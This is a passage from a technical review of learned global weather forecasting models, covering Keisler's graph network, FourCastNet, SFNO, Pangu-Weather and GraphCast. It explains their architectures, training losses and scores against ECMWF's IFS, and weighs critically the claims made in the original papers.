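Here $\hat x^{(k)}$ is the forecast after $k$ steps and $x^{(k)}$ the matching ERA5 state, for variable $v$, level $\ell$ and grid point $i$. The weight $a_i$ accounts for the area of the grid cell. Adjusting the parameters requires tracing their effect back through all $K$ passes, which normally means keeping every pass's intermediate results in memory. Keisler saved memory by discarding many of these results and recomputing them when needed. Training with four steps throughout, without the longer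 rollouts, gave only slightly worse forecasts.

The divisor $\sigma_v$ mattered more. Errors in kelvins and errors in metres per second need a common scale before they can be added. Modellers usually divide each variable's error by that variable's overall standard deviation, but Keisler divided by the standard deviation of the variable's change over three hours.

Suppose that temperature varies by 20 K across the globe but changes by only 1 K in three hours, while a wind component varies by 10 m/s and changes by 2 m/s. Errors of 1 K and 2 m/s are then each as large as the change the network has to predict. Dividing them by the overall variation gives 0.05 and 0.2, so after squaring, the wind error counts 16 times as much. If they are divided by the three-hour change instead, both equal 1 and count equally. Keisler also used a single $\sigma_v$ for all levels, so an error of 1 K has the same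 scale high up as near the ground. This rescaling worked much better than the usual one, and Keisler ranked it among the most important choices in the design.

### Keisler's results

In tests on data from 2016, the network had smaller Z500 and T850 errors than the models of Weyn and colleagues and of Rasp and Thuerey. Keisler attributed the improvement to the graph network, the denser state, the rescaled errors and a processor with more memory, but had not run clean experiments that removed one of these at a time. An early experiment gave only mild evidence that gathering information over equal distances, as the mesh does, works better than applying a filter on a latitude-longitude grid.

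The forecasts remained stable for about six days, then began to show hexagonal patterns. The mesh seemed to be the cause, because a slightly less accurate version that stayed on the latitude-longitude grid did not produce them. Keisler suggested fixing the problem by adding noise to the inputs during training, randomly varying the connections in the mesh, and using more than one past state as input. Google Research's *FAQ* for WeatherBench 2 describes the model as taking two input states, six hours apart, but the 2022 paper specifies one.

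Keisler compared the network with two physical models, ECMWF's forecast and the US Global Forecast System (GFS), using their 2020 scores outside the tropics on a 1.5 degree grid. The network started from ERA5, which draws on observations made up to 12 hours after the start of the forecast, so Keisler shifted the network's scores by six hours to compensate.

Keisler's abstract describes the network's results as "comparable" to those of GFS and ECMWF's model, at least on 1 degree scales and when started from reanalysis data. According to the caption of the graph of scores, the network generally outperforms GFS and "generally underperforms" ECMWF's model. The caption is the better summary because it ranks the three forecasts. *WeatherBench 2* is consistent with that ranking, describing the network's skill as comparable to "some operational" physical models. *GraphBench* (2025), a benchmark for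 graph networks, calls the work a key breakthrough but repeats the comparison with GFS and ECMWF without distinguishing between the two.

The network had weaknesses that these scores do not measure. The humidity maps became smoother during the rollout. Rasp and colleagues later found that the network's wind speeds became too low on average as lead time increased. They attributed this to training on each wind component separately, which can leave a network poor at representing how the components vary together.

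Keisler also trained a version of the network on 712 earlier GFS forecasts and connected it to live ones. As each new map from the physical model came out, the network used it to forecast the next three days, which GFS takes about 20 minutes to publish. On 25 January 2022, 22 minutes before GFS published its new forecast for ten days ahead, the network closely approximated how that forecast would differ from the previous one.

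### Why FourCastNet used a Fourier transform

Pathak and colleagues, most of them at the chip maker NVIDIA and at US universities, wanted to forecast wind near the ground and rainfall. Both depend on mountains, coasts and small storms that a coarse grid cannot show, and a 2-degree grid barely captures even a hurricane.

The convolutional networks of 2020 were hard to scale up to ERA5's full grid. Pathak and colleagues estimated that Rasp and Thuerey's residual network would need 83 gigabytes of memory to process a single training example at 0.25 degrees, while FourCastNet needed about 10. The 83-gigabyte estimate was low, because a filter three points wide covers much less ground on a fine grid and the network would therefore need more layers to connect places equally far apart.

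FourCastNet is based on the vision transformer, a type of network developed for images. It cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. In the standard design, self-attention then computes how strongly each token should influence every other token. This connects distant places within one layer, but $N$ tokens make $N^2$ pairs. FourCastNet's patches of 8 by 8 grid points give 90 × 180 = 16,200 tokens, which would make about 262 million pairs in every layer.

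FourCastNet replaces self-attention with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a map as a sum of regular waves. For example, the values 3, 1, −1 and 1 at four points on a ring are the sum of a constant 1 and a single wave, 2, 0, −2, 0. Halving the wave and adding the constant back gives 2, 1, 0, 1. This one multiplication changes the values on opposite sides of the ring without comparing pairs of points.

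Each patch covers 64 grid points with 20 fields, and the network turns these 1,280 numbers into a token $X_{a,b}$ of 768 numbers, where $a$ and $b$ give the patch's row and column. With $h=90$ rows and $w=180$ columns, the first step converts the tokens into waves:

$$z_{m,n}=\sum_{a,b}X_{a,b}\,e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{ma}{h}+\frac{nb}{w}\right)}$$

The exponential is a compact way of writing a wave with $m$ cycles from north to south and $n$ cycles around the globe. The sum runs over all the patches, so every $z_{m,n}$ contains information from the whole map. The second step adjusts the waves:

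$$\tilde z_{m,n}=S_\lambda\big(\text{MLP}(z_{m,n})\big),\qquad S_\lambda(x)=\text{sign}(x)\max(|x|-\lambda,\,0)$$

The MLP is a small two-layer network that strengthens some components and weakens others. The function $S_\lambda$ then moves every value towards zero by $\lambda=0.01$ and removes those smaller than that. For example, 0.05 becomes 0.04, and 0.008 becomes 0. The last step turns the waves back into a map and adds the original tokens:

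$$y_{a,b}=[\text{IDFT}(\tilde z)]_{a,b}+X_{a,b}$$

The IDFT inverts the transform from the first step. Another small network then mixes the numbers within each token. FourCastNet repeats these steps in 12 layers, then converts the tokens into a forecast of the 20 fields six hours ahead.

Computing the transform directly from its formula would also take about $N^2$ operations. The fast Fourier transform reuses partial sums shared by many waves and takes only about $N\log N$, or roughly 230,000 for 16,200 tokens, up to a constant factor. The advantage grows with resolution. Kurth, Subramanian and colleagues (2022), in a second paper titled *FourCastNet*, used 4 by 4 point patches, which gave 64,800 tokens. That is four times as many tokens, which means 16 times as many pairs for self-attention but less than five times as much work for the transform.

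### Two-step training and a separate network for rain

Pathak and colleagues trained FourCastNet on about 54,000 ERA5 states, taken every six hours from 1979 to 2015. They first trained it to forecast one step, for 80 passes through the data, and then fine-tuned it on two steps for another 50 passes. Weyn and colleagues had also trained on two steps, while Keisler had used a much longer rollout.

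FourCastNet predicts rain with a separate network. Rain is harder to predict than wind or pressure because it is zero at most places and times and very heavy at a few. It also has little direct influence on the other fields over a forecast. The rain network takes FourCastNet's 20 forecast fields and estimates the rain that falls over six hours. This estimate never goes back into the rollout, so errors in it cannot affect the rest of the forecast.

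The rain network uses a logarithm of the rainfall $p$, $\log(1+p/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is 0.01 mm. On this scale 1 mm of rain becomes 4.6 and 100 mm becomes 9.2, so a few downpours do not dominate the training. Pathak and colleagues also chose this scale to discourage the network from simply predicting no rain.

### What Pathak and colleagues claimed

Pathak and colleagues reported that FourCastNet was comparable to the IFS on RMSE and ACC at lead times of up to three days, and "close behind" on all its variables for up to a week. At about 48 hours or less, it beat the IFS on at least one of the two scores for some variables, including rain, wind and temperature. The abstract mentions the better results for rain and other small-scale variables but omits the 48-hour limit. But when discussing computing requirements, Pathak and colleagues acknowledge that the IFS is "generally more accurate".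 Later that year, Kurth and colleagues described FourCastNet as "approaching" the state of the art.

The IFS forecast in this comparison was also weaker than HRES. Pathak and colleagues called their work the first direct comparison with the high-resolution IFS, but they took the forecasts from a shared archive and stated that the model that produced them ran on an 18 km grid. ECMWF used that grid for its ensemble and ran HRES at 9 km. The sample was small too, with 36 starting dates in 2018 for Z500 and T850 and about 180 for wind and rain. FourCastNet's short-range wins therefore do not show that it was better than HRES at any lead time.

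The advance over earlier networks was clearer. When Pathak and colleagues coarsened FourCastNet's maps to about 2 degrees, its forecasts of Z500 and of temperature near the ground were much more accurate than those of Weyn and colleagues. There is no such comparison between FourCastNet and Keisler's network, because the two papers used different test years, regions and physical forecasts.

FourCastNet did less well on extremes. It underestimated the heaviest rain by about 35 percent, compared with about 15 percent for the IFS. Both underestimated strong winds by only a few percent. In a test on Hurricane Michael, which grew from a tropical depression to a category 5 hurricane in about three days in October 2018, FourCastNet forecast the path and much of the strengthening but underestimated the sharp pressure drop between 36 and 48 hours.

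For the Michael forecast, Pathak and colleagues made a 100-member ensemble by adding random noise to the starting state. Over many test dates, the mean of such ensembles was more accurate than a single FourCastNet run after about 70 hours for wind near the ground and 100 hours for Z500. Large ensembles were quick to produce because a single week-long forecast took less than two seconds.

Pathak and colleagues claimed that FourCastNet was about 45,000 times as fast as the IFS per computer. They estimated that figure for a hypothetical 18 km version, and the actual 30 km version was about three times faster. But the IFS calculates many more variables at many more levels, and ran on a different type of processor.

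### What the spherical version repaired

The transform in FourCastNet assumes that the map repeats in both directions, so anything leaving one edge comes back at the opposite edge. This is correct from east to west, but from north to south it makes the North Pole a neighbour of the South Pole. A path that crosses the North Pole actually continues south on the other side of the Arctic.

*Comparing and Contrasting DLWP Backbones on Navier-Stokes and Atmospheric Dynamics* (2024), a controlled comparison, suggests how much the shape of the map matters. A Fourier network did best on a simulated fluid that actually repeated in both directions. On real weather, plain Fourier networks fell behind several other types, including FourCastNet, at lead times up to 14 days.

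Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2023), in *Spherical Fourier Neural Operators*, replaced the flat waves with spherical harmonics, which are the natural wave patterns of a sphere. The resulting network is known as SFNO. A field $u$ at colatitude $\theta$ (the angle from the North Pole) and longitude $\varphi$ becomes

$$u(\theta,\varphi)=\sum_{l}\sum_{|m|\le l}\hat u(l,m)\,Y_l^m(\theta,\varphi)$$

where $Y_l^m$ is a wave pattern with $|m|$ cycles around the globe, and a larger $l$ means finer detail overall. In its basic form, an SFNO layer multiplies each coefficient by a learned weight,

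$$\hat u(l,m)\;\to\;\kappa_l\,\hat u(l,m)$$

The weight depends only on $l$, so the layer treats all directions alike. On a flat map, a convolution gives the same result wherever a pattern sits, because the whole map can slide sideways. *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025) points out that a sphere can't be slid this way and that rotations take the place of sliding. Rotating a pattern mixes only spherical harmonics with the same $l$. Because these share one weight, rotating the map before or after the layer gives the same result. The Earth's continents and rotation axis make some places different from others, so Bonev and colleagues also gave the network learned information about location.

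They compared flat and spherical networks on ERA5 at 0.25 degrees. The linear versions multiply the waves by learned weights, as above, while the non-linear versions pass them through a small network, as FourCastNet does. The table gives the Z500 ACC at day 5.

| Network | After one-step training | After two-step fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, linear | 0.745 | 0.804 |
| Flat, non-linear | 0.853 | 0.868 |
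| Spherical, linear | 0.859 | 0.873 |
| Spherical, non-linear | 0.836 | 0.860 |

Memory limits forced the flat linear network to use far fewer numbers per location, which put it at a disadvantage. Among the other three, the spherical transform made little difference at day 5. Two-step fine-tuning improved all four networks, which is cleaner evidence that multi-step training helps than the evidence in either 2022 paper.

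The new transform made long rollouts more stable. SFNO ran for a full year, or 1,460 steps, and still produced plausible weather, whereas a comparable flat network was stable for only 25 days. FourCastNet's original design broke down early, with visible artefacts across the whole map. In the better flat networks, the artefacts were weaker and grew towards the poles. *Advancing Parsimonious Deep Learning Weather Prediction using the HEALPix Mesh* (2023) notes that SFNO also dropped much of the vision transformer, so the transform does not account for every difference from FourCastNet. However, the flat networks in Bonev and colleagues' tests shared many of SFNO's other changes, so they are a fairer comparison than FourCastNet for judging the transform's effect.

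A simulation that stays stable for a year is useful for simulating climate, but it does not predict the weather a year ahead. Bonev and colleagues claimed skill comparable to the IFS's for forecasts up to two weeks ahead, based on 730 forecasts for 2018. Several later weather and climate models use SFNO, according to *A library for differentiable signal processing and machine learning on the sphere* (2026). FourCastNet 3 combines SFNO's global waves with layers that work on local detail.

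## Pangu-Weather, November 2022

FourCastNet had brought learned forecasts to ERA5's full 0.25 degree grid, but it was still less accurate than the IFS. In November 2022 a team at Huawei Cloud presented a model that used the same grid and had smaller errors than the IFS for every variable they compared, at lead times of up to a week. Bi, Xie and colleagues wrote in *Pangu-Weather* (2022) that the model "ends the debate" on whether learned models can surpass physical ones. Their *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* (2023), the version published in *Nature* the following July, limited the claim to tests on reanalysis data.

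"Pangu-Weather: A 3D High-Resolution Model for Fast and Accurate Global Weather Forecast" argues that earlier networks fell short because they treated the atmosphere as a set of flat maps and had to be run too many times in succession to reach the medium range. Pangu-Weather therefore uses a three-dimensional network, with four copies trained on different time steps.

### Three-dimensional patches

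Pangu-Weather takes in the state of the atmosphere at one time and predicts the same fields at a later time. Five variables describe the upper air on 13 pressure levels from 1,000 to 50 hPa: geopotential, temperature, specific humidity, and the west-east and south-north components of the wind. Four more describe the air near the surface: temperature at two metres, the two wind components at ten metres, and sea-level pressure. Each state therefore has 69 fields and about 72 million numbers, more than three times as many as in FourCastNet. The input also includes fixed maps of terrain, land and sea, and soil type.

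Like FourCastNet, the network first cuts the data into patches and turns each patch into a token. Unlike FourCastNet's flat patches, its upper-air patches are blocks that span 4 by 4 grid points and two neighbouring pressure levels. With five variables at each point, a block holds 2 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 160 numbers, which become a token of 192 numbers. The 13 levels, padded with an empty one, give seven layers of tokens, and the surface fields add an eighth. The result is a grid of 8 × 360 × 181 tokens, about 521,000, with neighbours vertically as well as horizontally.

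### Attention within shifting windows

The tokens exchange information by self-attention, which FourCastNet had replaced with a Fourier transform. From each token $i$ the network computes three lists of numbers: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The new content of token $i$ is a weighted average of the values of the tokens $j$ around it:

$$y_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt D}+B_{ij}$$

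The score $s_{ij}$ is high when the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$. $D$ is the length of the query, and $B_{ij}$ is a bias that depends on where the two tokens are. The exponentials turn the scores into positive weights that add to 1. Suppose a token draws on two others, with values of 10 and 14. If their scores are equal, the result is 12. If a bias adds 1 to the second score, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73 and the result is 12.9.

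Comparing every token with every other would require about 270 billion pairs in each layer. Bi and colleagues instead used a method from the Swin transformer, a network for images. The method divides the tokens into windows and computes attention only within each window. Pangu-Weather's windows hold at most 2 × 12 × 6 = 144 tokens, which cuts the number of pairs to about 75 million. In the first layers, a window spans 12 degrees of longitude, 6 degrees of latitude and up to four pressure levels.

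Tokens on opposite sides of a fixed window boundary could never exchange information, so the windows shift by half their size from one layer to the next. This puts tokens from both sides of an old boundary in the same window. The shift leaves half-windows at the eastern and western edges of the map, and the network joins them because those edges meet on the globe. It does not join the northern and southern edges, so it avoids FourCastNet's error of making the two poles neighbours.

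The network has 16 attention layers. After the first two, it merges each group of four neighbouring tokens at the same height into one, which doubles both horizontal dimensions of a window, to 24 by 12 degrees. The next twelve layers use this coarser resolution, and the last two use the original one. A link from the early layers to the late ones preserves fine detail, as in the U-Net of Weyn and colleagues.

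### A bias for each latitude and height

In the Swin transformer, the bias $B$ depends only on the offset between two tokens. That suits photographs, where an object can appear anywhere. On a latitude-longitude map, however, the same offset spans a shorter distance towards the poles. Typical winds and temperatures also change with latitude and height.

Bi and colleagues therefore gave each band of latitude and height its own set of biases. All longitudes in a band share the same set, because the spacing along a row is constant. The first attention layer has 527 times as many bias values as it would in the original design, but computation stays the same. About 40 million of the 64 million parameters in one network are biases.

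How much these two inventions contributed is doubtful. Bi and colleagues credited the three-dimensional design with much of their lead over FourCastNet, but training took too much computation for them to test many alternatives. To, Quinting and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural insights into and training methodology optimization of Pangu-Weather*, later removed the new parts one at a time from a smaller version of the 24-hour network and concluded that neither was crucial. With the ordinary Swin bias, the network's lowest validation error was unchanged at 0.143 on the measure used in training. With attention only between tokens at different horizontal positions, the lowest error rose to 0.148, but the network reached it after 263 passes through the data instead of 360.

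They could not rule out that the original design would do better with other training settings, because the smaller version was sensitive to them and sometimes failed to train properly. Their two-dimensional network also still received data from all 13 levels, packed into each token. The experiment therefore casts doubt on the value of attention between heights, but not on the value of detailed vertical data, which FourCastNet lacked.

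The amount of data and training clearly mattered. In the notes to their published code, *Pangu Weather*, Bi, Xie and colleagues describe a light version with the same design but coarser patches, trained on 11 years of data with less than 1 percent of the full model's computation. Its Z500 error at day 5 was 338 m²/s², slightly worse than the IFS's, while the full model's was 297.

### Training

Bi and colleagues trained Pangu-Weather on 341,880 hourly states from 1979 to 2017, used 2019 to check the training, and kept 2018 for the main test. They minimised the average absolute error instead of the usual squared error, so an error of 4 K counted four times as much as an error of 1 K, rather than 16 times.

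Pangu-Weather's developers divided each field by its overall standard deviation, the method that had worked poorly for Keisler. They then weighted each variable by the inverse of its average error in an early training run, so that all variables contributed about equally to the training loss. The effect was similar to that of Keisler's rescaling. Geopotential received a weight of 3.00 and the south-north wind 0.54. Each network trained for 100 passes through the data, which took about 16 days on 192 graphics processors, and the errors were still falling at the end.

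### Four networks for one forecast

The four networks have the same design and forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead, respectively. To reach a given lead time, the program always takes the longest step that fits. A 56-hour forecast uses the 24-hour network twice, the 6-hour network once and the 1-hour network twice, for a total of five passes. The 1-hour network alone would need 56. Since each step length divides the next longer one, this rule gives the smallest possible number of passes.

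| Lead time | Steps in hours | Passes | Passes with the 1-hour network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 hours | 6 + 6 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 1 | 6 | 23 |
| 56 hours | 24 + 24 + 6 + 1 + 1 | 5 | 56 |
| 71 hours | 24 + 24 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 1 | 8 | 71 |
| 72 hours | 24 + 24 + 24 | 3 | 72 |
| 7 days | seven steps of 24 | 7 | 168 |

As in any rollout, errors build up with every pass. A 24-hour pass adds more error than a 1-hour pass, but far less than 24 times as much. If a 1-hour pass added 0.1 units of error and a 24-hour pass added 1 unit, and the errors simply accumulated, a one-day forecast would be off by 2.4 units with the 1-hour network and by 1 unit with the 24-hour network. In tests on March 2018, Bi and colleagues found that errors grew much faster when they ran the 1-hour network alone for a week than when they used the 24-hour network. They did not include steps longer than 24 hours in the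 final system because such networks are much harder to train.

Weyn and colleagues, Keisler and the FourCastNet team had all addressed the same problem by training over several passes. Bi and colleagues trained each network on single steps only, because training on two passes would have doubled the memory needed and they preferred to use that memory for a larger network. Training over several passes reduces the penalty for taking many steps, which may explain why Keisler had found a 6-hour step better than a 12-hour one, whereas a 24-hour step worked so well for Bi and colleagues.

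Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, measured the difference by running each of the four published networks on its own. The Z500 ACC stayed above 0.6 for 9.3 days with the 24-hour network and 2.0 days with the 1-hour network. They argue that this gap comes from what each network learns as well as from the number of passes. In the atmosphere, errors in small, fast-changing features grow quickly and spread to larger scales. Hourly data contain more of this fast variation, so a network trained on them also learns some of the rapid error growth, while a 24-hour network learns only the average effect of the small features on the large ones.

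To test this, they made tiny changes to the starting state. With the 1-hour network, the smallest changes grew fastest, much as they do in a physical model. With the 24-hour network, changes of all sizes grew slowly and at the same rate. The evidence from Pangu-Weather alone is not conclusive, because its 1-hour network also needs 24 times as many passes and generates small-scale variation that ERA5 barely contains. A simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones provides stronger evidence. Networks trained on all its variables at the shortest time step forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than networks trained on only the slow variables at steps ten times as long.

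### Jumps between neighbouring hours

Under the chaining rule, a 71-hour forecast takes eight passes and a 72-hour forecast only three, as the table shows. For humidity at 500 hPa and temperature near the ground, Bi and colleagues found the forecast for hour 71 much less accurate than the one for hour 72. The two forecasts share their first 48 hours and are then computed separately, so nothing ensures that the map for hour 72 could have developed from the map for hour 71. Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, warned that switching between networks can cause unphysical jumps. A user who follows a storm hour by hour might see it shift or change strength for no meteorological reason.

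Bi and colleagues noted that running the 24-hour network three times from the state one hour before the start would give a better forecast for hour 71. Neighbouring hours would still come from separate chains, and the paper left this inconsistency as an open problem. *HourGlass* (2026) instead uses a second network to fill in the hours between the six-hourly maps of a single forecast. Applied to ECMWF's own learned model, it produced hourly errors that closely followed those of the IFS, without artificial jumps within the six-hour intervals.

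### The scores for 2018

Bi and colleagues checked their forecasts against ERA5. For the upper-air fields, they started two forecasts a day, at 00 and 12 UTC. For the surface fields, they used the FourCastNet team's wider spacing, starting a forecast every nine days for temperature and every two days for wind. Starting one every six hours instead barely changed Pangu-Weather's surface errors. The table gives the RMSE at day 3 and day 5.

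| Field | IFS | FourCastNet | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z500, m²/s² | 152.8 / 333.7 | – / 484.5 | 134.5 / 296.7 |
| T850, K | 1.37 / 2.06 | – | 1.14 / 1.79 |
| Temperature at 2 m, K | 1.34 / 1.75 | 1.39 / 2.00 | 1.05 / 1.53 |
| West-east wind at 10 m, m/s | 1.94 / 2.90 | 2.24 / 3.41 | 1.61 / 2.53 |

Pangu-Weather's errors were 11 to 22 percent smaller than the IFS's. Its Z500 error at day 5 was equivalent to about 30 metres of height, against 34 for the IFS. At day 3, its Z500 error was half the 268 m²/s² that Rasp and Thuerey's best network had scored two years earlier. Pangu-Weather also had a higher ACC than the IFS for every variable tested. For four variables at 500 hPa, its five-day ACC was higher in every month with data, and its lead was largest in April and May, when both models did worst.

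The comparison omits the upper-air forecasts for December because of a server failure at ECMWF. For the surface fields, Bi and colleagues read the scores of the IFS and FourCastNet off the graphs in the FourCastNet paper. Results for 2020 and 2021 were similar to those for 2018.

The Pangu-Weather paper also expressed the model's lead over the IFS as a "forecast time gain", the average difference between the lead times at which two models are equally accurate. The gain was typically 10 to 15 hours, and more than 24 hours for humidity. The Z500 figures in the table agree with this. If the IFS error grew linearly between day 3 and day 5, it reached 296.7 after about 110 hours, ten hours before Pangu-Weather's did. Physical forecasts usually gained one day of lead time per decade, so they needed four to six years to gain 10 to 15 hours.

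Part of the gain came from the starting state. Pangu-Weather started from ERA5, which was also the reference for scoring the forecasts, while the IFS started from ECMWF's operational analysis. Bonavita estimates that the later observations in ERA5 are worth about six hours of lead time. Keisler had corrected for this advantage, but Bi and colleagues did not. The IFS forecasts also had an error from the outset because their starting analysis differed from ERA5. The claim that Pangu-Weather led from the first hour is therefore much weaker than the claim that it led at day 5. According to the notes to the published code, starting from ECMWF's operational fields often makes Pangu-Weather slightly less accurate, mainly for temperature near the ground.

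It is also uncertain whether the IFS forecast in the table was HRES. Bi and colleagues call it the "operational IFS" and took it from the same shared archive as the FourCastNet team. They compare their grid with that of the ensemble's control run, and use HRES only for tropical cyclones, as "a stronger competitor". This suggests the scores are for the 18 km control run. Still, Chantry, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues found in *The rise of machine learning in weather forecasting* (2023) that Pangu-Weather was a legitimate rival to HRES on these scores when ECMWF ran the model itself.

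One pass of the model takes 1.4 seconds on a single graphics processor, so Bi and colleagues could also run 100-member ensembles, made by adding random noise to the starting state. The ensemble mean was slightly worse than a single forecast at day 1 but better from about day 5. At day 7 it reduced the Z500 error from 500 to 451 m²/s². The members differed too little from one another, so the ensemble understated the forecast's uncertainty.

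### Tropical cyclone tracks

For tropical cyclones, Bi and colleagues compared Pangu-Weather with HRES itself. They measured the distance between the forecast position of each storm's eye and its position in IBTrACS, an international archive of storm tracks, for 88 named storms from 2018.

| Mean position error | HRES | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | 162 km | 120 km |
| Day 5 | 272 km | 196 km |

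Their program found the eye by looking for the lowest sea-level pressure near the storm's previous position, in six-hour steps. It also checked that the air nearby was rotating strongly enough and, if the storm was over land, that the wind was strong enough. For Typhoon Yutu, Pangu-Weather forecast the correct path to the Philippines six days before landfall. HRES at first forecast a turn to the northeast, and predicted the correct path about two days later than Pangu-Weather.

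In the *Nature* paper, Bi and colleagues call the comparison "somewhat unfair", again because only Pangu-Weather started from ERA5. They also downloaded finished tracks for HRES but ran their own tracking program on Pangu-Weather's maps, so some of the gap may come from the tracking method. In ECMWF's re-run, the two models were about equally accurate overall.

The track errors measure a storm's position, not its strength. Pangu-Weather's forecasts of a storm's lowest pressure were often 50 hPa too high, which would make an intense typhoon look like a modest depression. Bi and colleagues attributed this mainly to ERA5, which also underestimates cyclone intensity.

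### What Pangu-Weather does not forecast

ERA5 has more than 1,000 fields, counting each pressure level separately, and Pangu-Weather forecasts 69 of them. The most important omission is precipitation, which FourCastNet forecast with a separate network. Bi and colleagues suggested that the lack of rainfall data might also weaken forecasts of small-scale extremes such as tornado outbreaks. Pangu-Weather also doesn't forecast cloud, snow or anything above the 50 hPa level.

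Pangu-Weather also doesn't forecast vertical wind, which Keisler's network did. Forecasters care about vertical wind because rising air produces clouds and rain. It can be estimated from the horizontal wind, since air that flows together near the ground has to rise. Bonavita did this for a few days in September 2023 and found that the vertical motion in Pangu-Weather's forecasts was about 40 percent weaker than in IFS forecasts at ERA5's resolution.

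## GraphCast and FengWu, December 2022 to April 2023

GraphCast forecasts 227 fields, including vertical wind and precipitation, which Pangu-Weather does not forecast. Google DeepMind described the model in a preprint on 24 December 2022, less than two months after Pangu-Weather, and *Science* published the paper, *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, online the following November. In it, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) reported that GraphCast beat HRES on 90 percent of 1,380 targets. In April 2023 a team led by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory presented another model, FengWu. Chen, Han and colleagues (2023) reported in *FengWu* that it beat GraphCast on 80 percent of the targets they compared, and claimed skilful forecasts up to 10.75 days ahead.

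### What GraphCast took over from Keisler

GraphCast is a graph network with an encoder, a processor and a decoder, the same three stages as Keisler's. Like Keisler, Lam and colleagues measured each error relative to how much the field normally changes, and trained on rollouts of up to 12 steps. Keisler had drawn heavily on a method for simulating physical systems that Pfaff and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2021, and several of that method's developers later worked on GraphCast.

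The largest change was in scale.

| | Keisler | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 1 degree | 0.25 degree |
| States taken in | 1 | 2 |
| Pressure levels | 13 | 37 |
| Fields forecast | 78 | 227 |
| Numbers in one state | about 5 million | about 236 million |
| Mesh nodes | 5,882 | 40,962 |
| Longest mesh edges | about 330 km | about 7,000 km |
| Rounds of messages | 9 | 16 |
| Parameters | 6.7 million | 36.7 million |

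GraphCast forecasts the same six upper-air variables as Keisler's model: temperature, geopotential, humidity and three wind components. It does so on all 37 pressure levels of the public ERA5 data, from 1,000 hPa near sea level to 1 hPa almost 50 km up. It also forecasts five surface fields: temperature at two metres, two wind components at ten metres, sea-level pressure and precipitation.

GraphCast starts from the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier. Having both shows which way a trough is moving and whether it is deepening, as well as where it is. Keisler had suggested that using several states might prevent the hexagonal patterns that spoiled longer forecasts. In pilot experiments, Lam and colleagues found that two input states worked better than one, but a third did not help enough to justify the extra memory. The network also receives the incoming sunlight,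 the time of day and year, the terrain height and a map of land and sea.

### Long edges on a fine mesh

GraphCast's mesh starts as an icosahedron with 12 nodes, joined by edges about 7,000 km long. Each round of splitting divides every triangle into four by adding a node in the middle of each edge, which gives 42 nodes, then 162, and after six rounds 40,962, about 120 km apart. GraphCast connects this final set of nodes with the edges of all seven meshes, from the coarsest to the finest, whereas Keisler's network sent messages only along the short edges of a single mesh.

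The long edges let messages travel far across a fine mesh in few rounds. Without them, messages would travel only 120 km per round, so 16 rounds would carry them about 1,900 km, less than the 3,000 km that Keisler's nine rounds covered. More rounds would extend the reach but take more memory and computation.

With all seven sets of edges, any place can in principle influence any other within a single six-hour step. Every node that a split adds is connected to two nodes of the coarser mesh, so a message from anywhere can reach one of the original 12 nodes in at most six rounds. It then needs at most three rounds to reach any other original node, and six more to reach any point on the finest mesh. The total is at most 15 rounds, and GraphCast has 16. Most pairs of places have no physical connection over six hours, so the network has to learn to ignore the links between them.

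To test the design, Lam and colleagues trained a version with only the finest edges. It was less accurate for every variable, except in forecasts beyond five days at 50 hPa. The long edges helped most with geopotential and sea-level pressure in the first five days. These fields vary over thousands of kilometres, so a wider reach should help them most. Lam and colleagues had better evidence for the long edges than Keisler had for the mesh itself, or Bi and colleagues had for their three-dimensional attention.

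The encoder and decoder link this mesh to about a million grid points. Each mesh node receives messages from the grid points around it, about 40 on average, and condenses them into 512 numbers. After the 16 rounds, each grid point receives messages from the three corners of the mesh triangle that contains it. The decoder combines these messages with the encoder's output for that grid point, which preserves fine detail, as it does in Keisler's network.

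### Which errors count in training

The quantity that Lam and colleagues minimised is close to Keisler's. Apart from averaging over training examples and grid points, it is

$$J=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j,i}a_i\,w_j\left(\frac{\hat x^{(k)}_{j,i}-x^{(k)}_{j,i}}{\sigma_j}\right)^2$$

where $\hat x^{(k)}$ is the forecast after $k$ steps, $x^{(k)}$ the ERA5 state for the same time, $j$ one of the 227 fields and $a_i$ the area weight of grid point $i$. The divisor $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the field's change over six hours. Keisler had used one divisor for all levels of a variable, whereas GraphCast has a separate one for each level.

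For the upper-air fields, Lam and colleagues chose to make the weight $w_j$ proportional to pressure, so a rescaled error at 500 hPa counts ten times as much as one of the same size at 50 hPa. The nine highest levels, from 50 hPa upwards, together receive less than 1 percent of a variable's total weight. This directs the training towards the dense lower atmosphere, where people live and most weather occurs. Keisler had used a similar factor for air density and found that it made little difference, but that network had only one level as high as 50 hPa. For the surface fields, Lam and colleagues set the weights by hand, at 1 for temperature and 0.1 for each of the other four.

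For the first 300,000 parameter updates, the network was trained to forecast a single step. Over the last 11,000, the training rollout grew from 2 steps to 12, by one step every 1,000 updates. Starting with single steps saves computation, because a 12-step rollout requires 12 passes through the network for each update. Keisler had trained on four steps from the start.

Training on longer rollouts improved the forecasts at long lead times but made them worse at short ones. The model uses the same parameters for every pass, and the best parameters for tomorrow's weather differ from the best ones for next week's. Also, when the weather at day 3 is uncertain, forecasts close to the average of the possible outcomes tend to have lower squared error, so training on longer rollouts favours smoother maps.

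### What the 90 percent counts

A target in the GraphCast paper is one variable at one level and one lead time, such as temperature at 850 hPa five days ahead. Lam and colleagues scored 69 fields: five upper-air variables on each of 13 levels, plus four surface fields. They scored each field every 12 hours up to ten days ahead, which gives 20 lead times and 1,380 targets. The preprint had counted 2,760 targets, which matches the same 69 fields at six-hour intervals. GraphCast beat ECMWF's high-resolution forecast on about the same share of targets in both versions.

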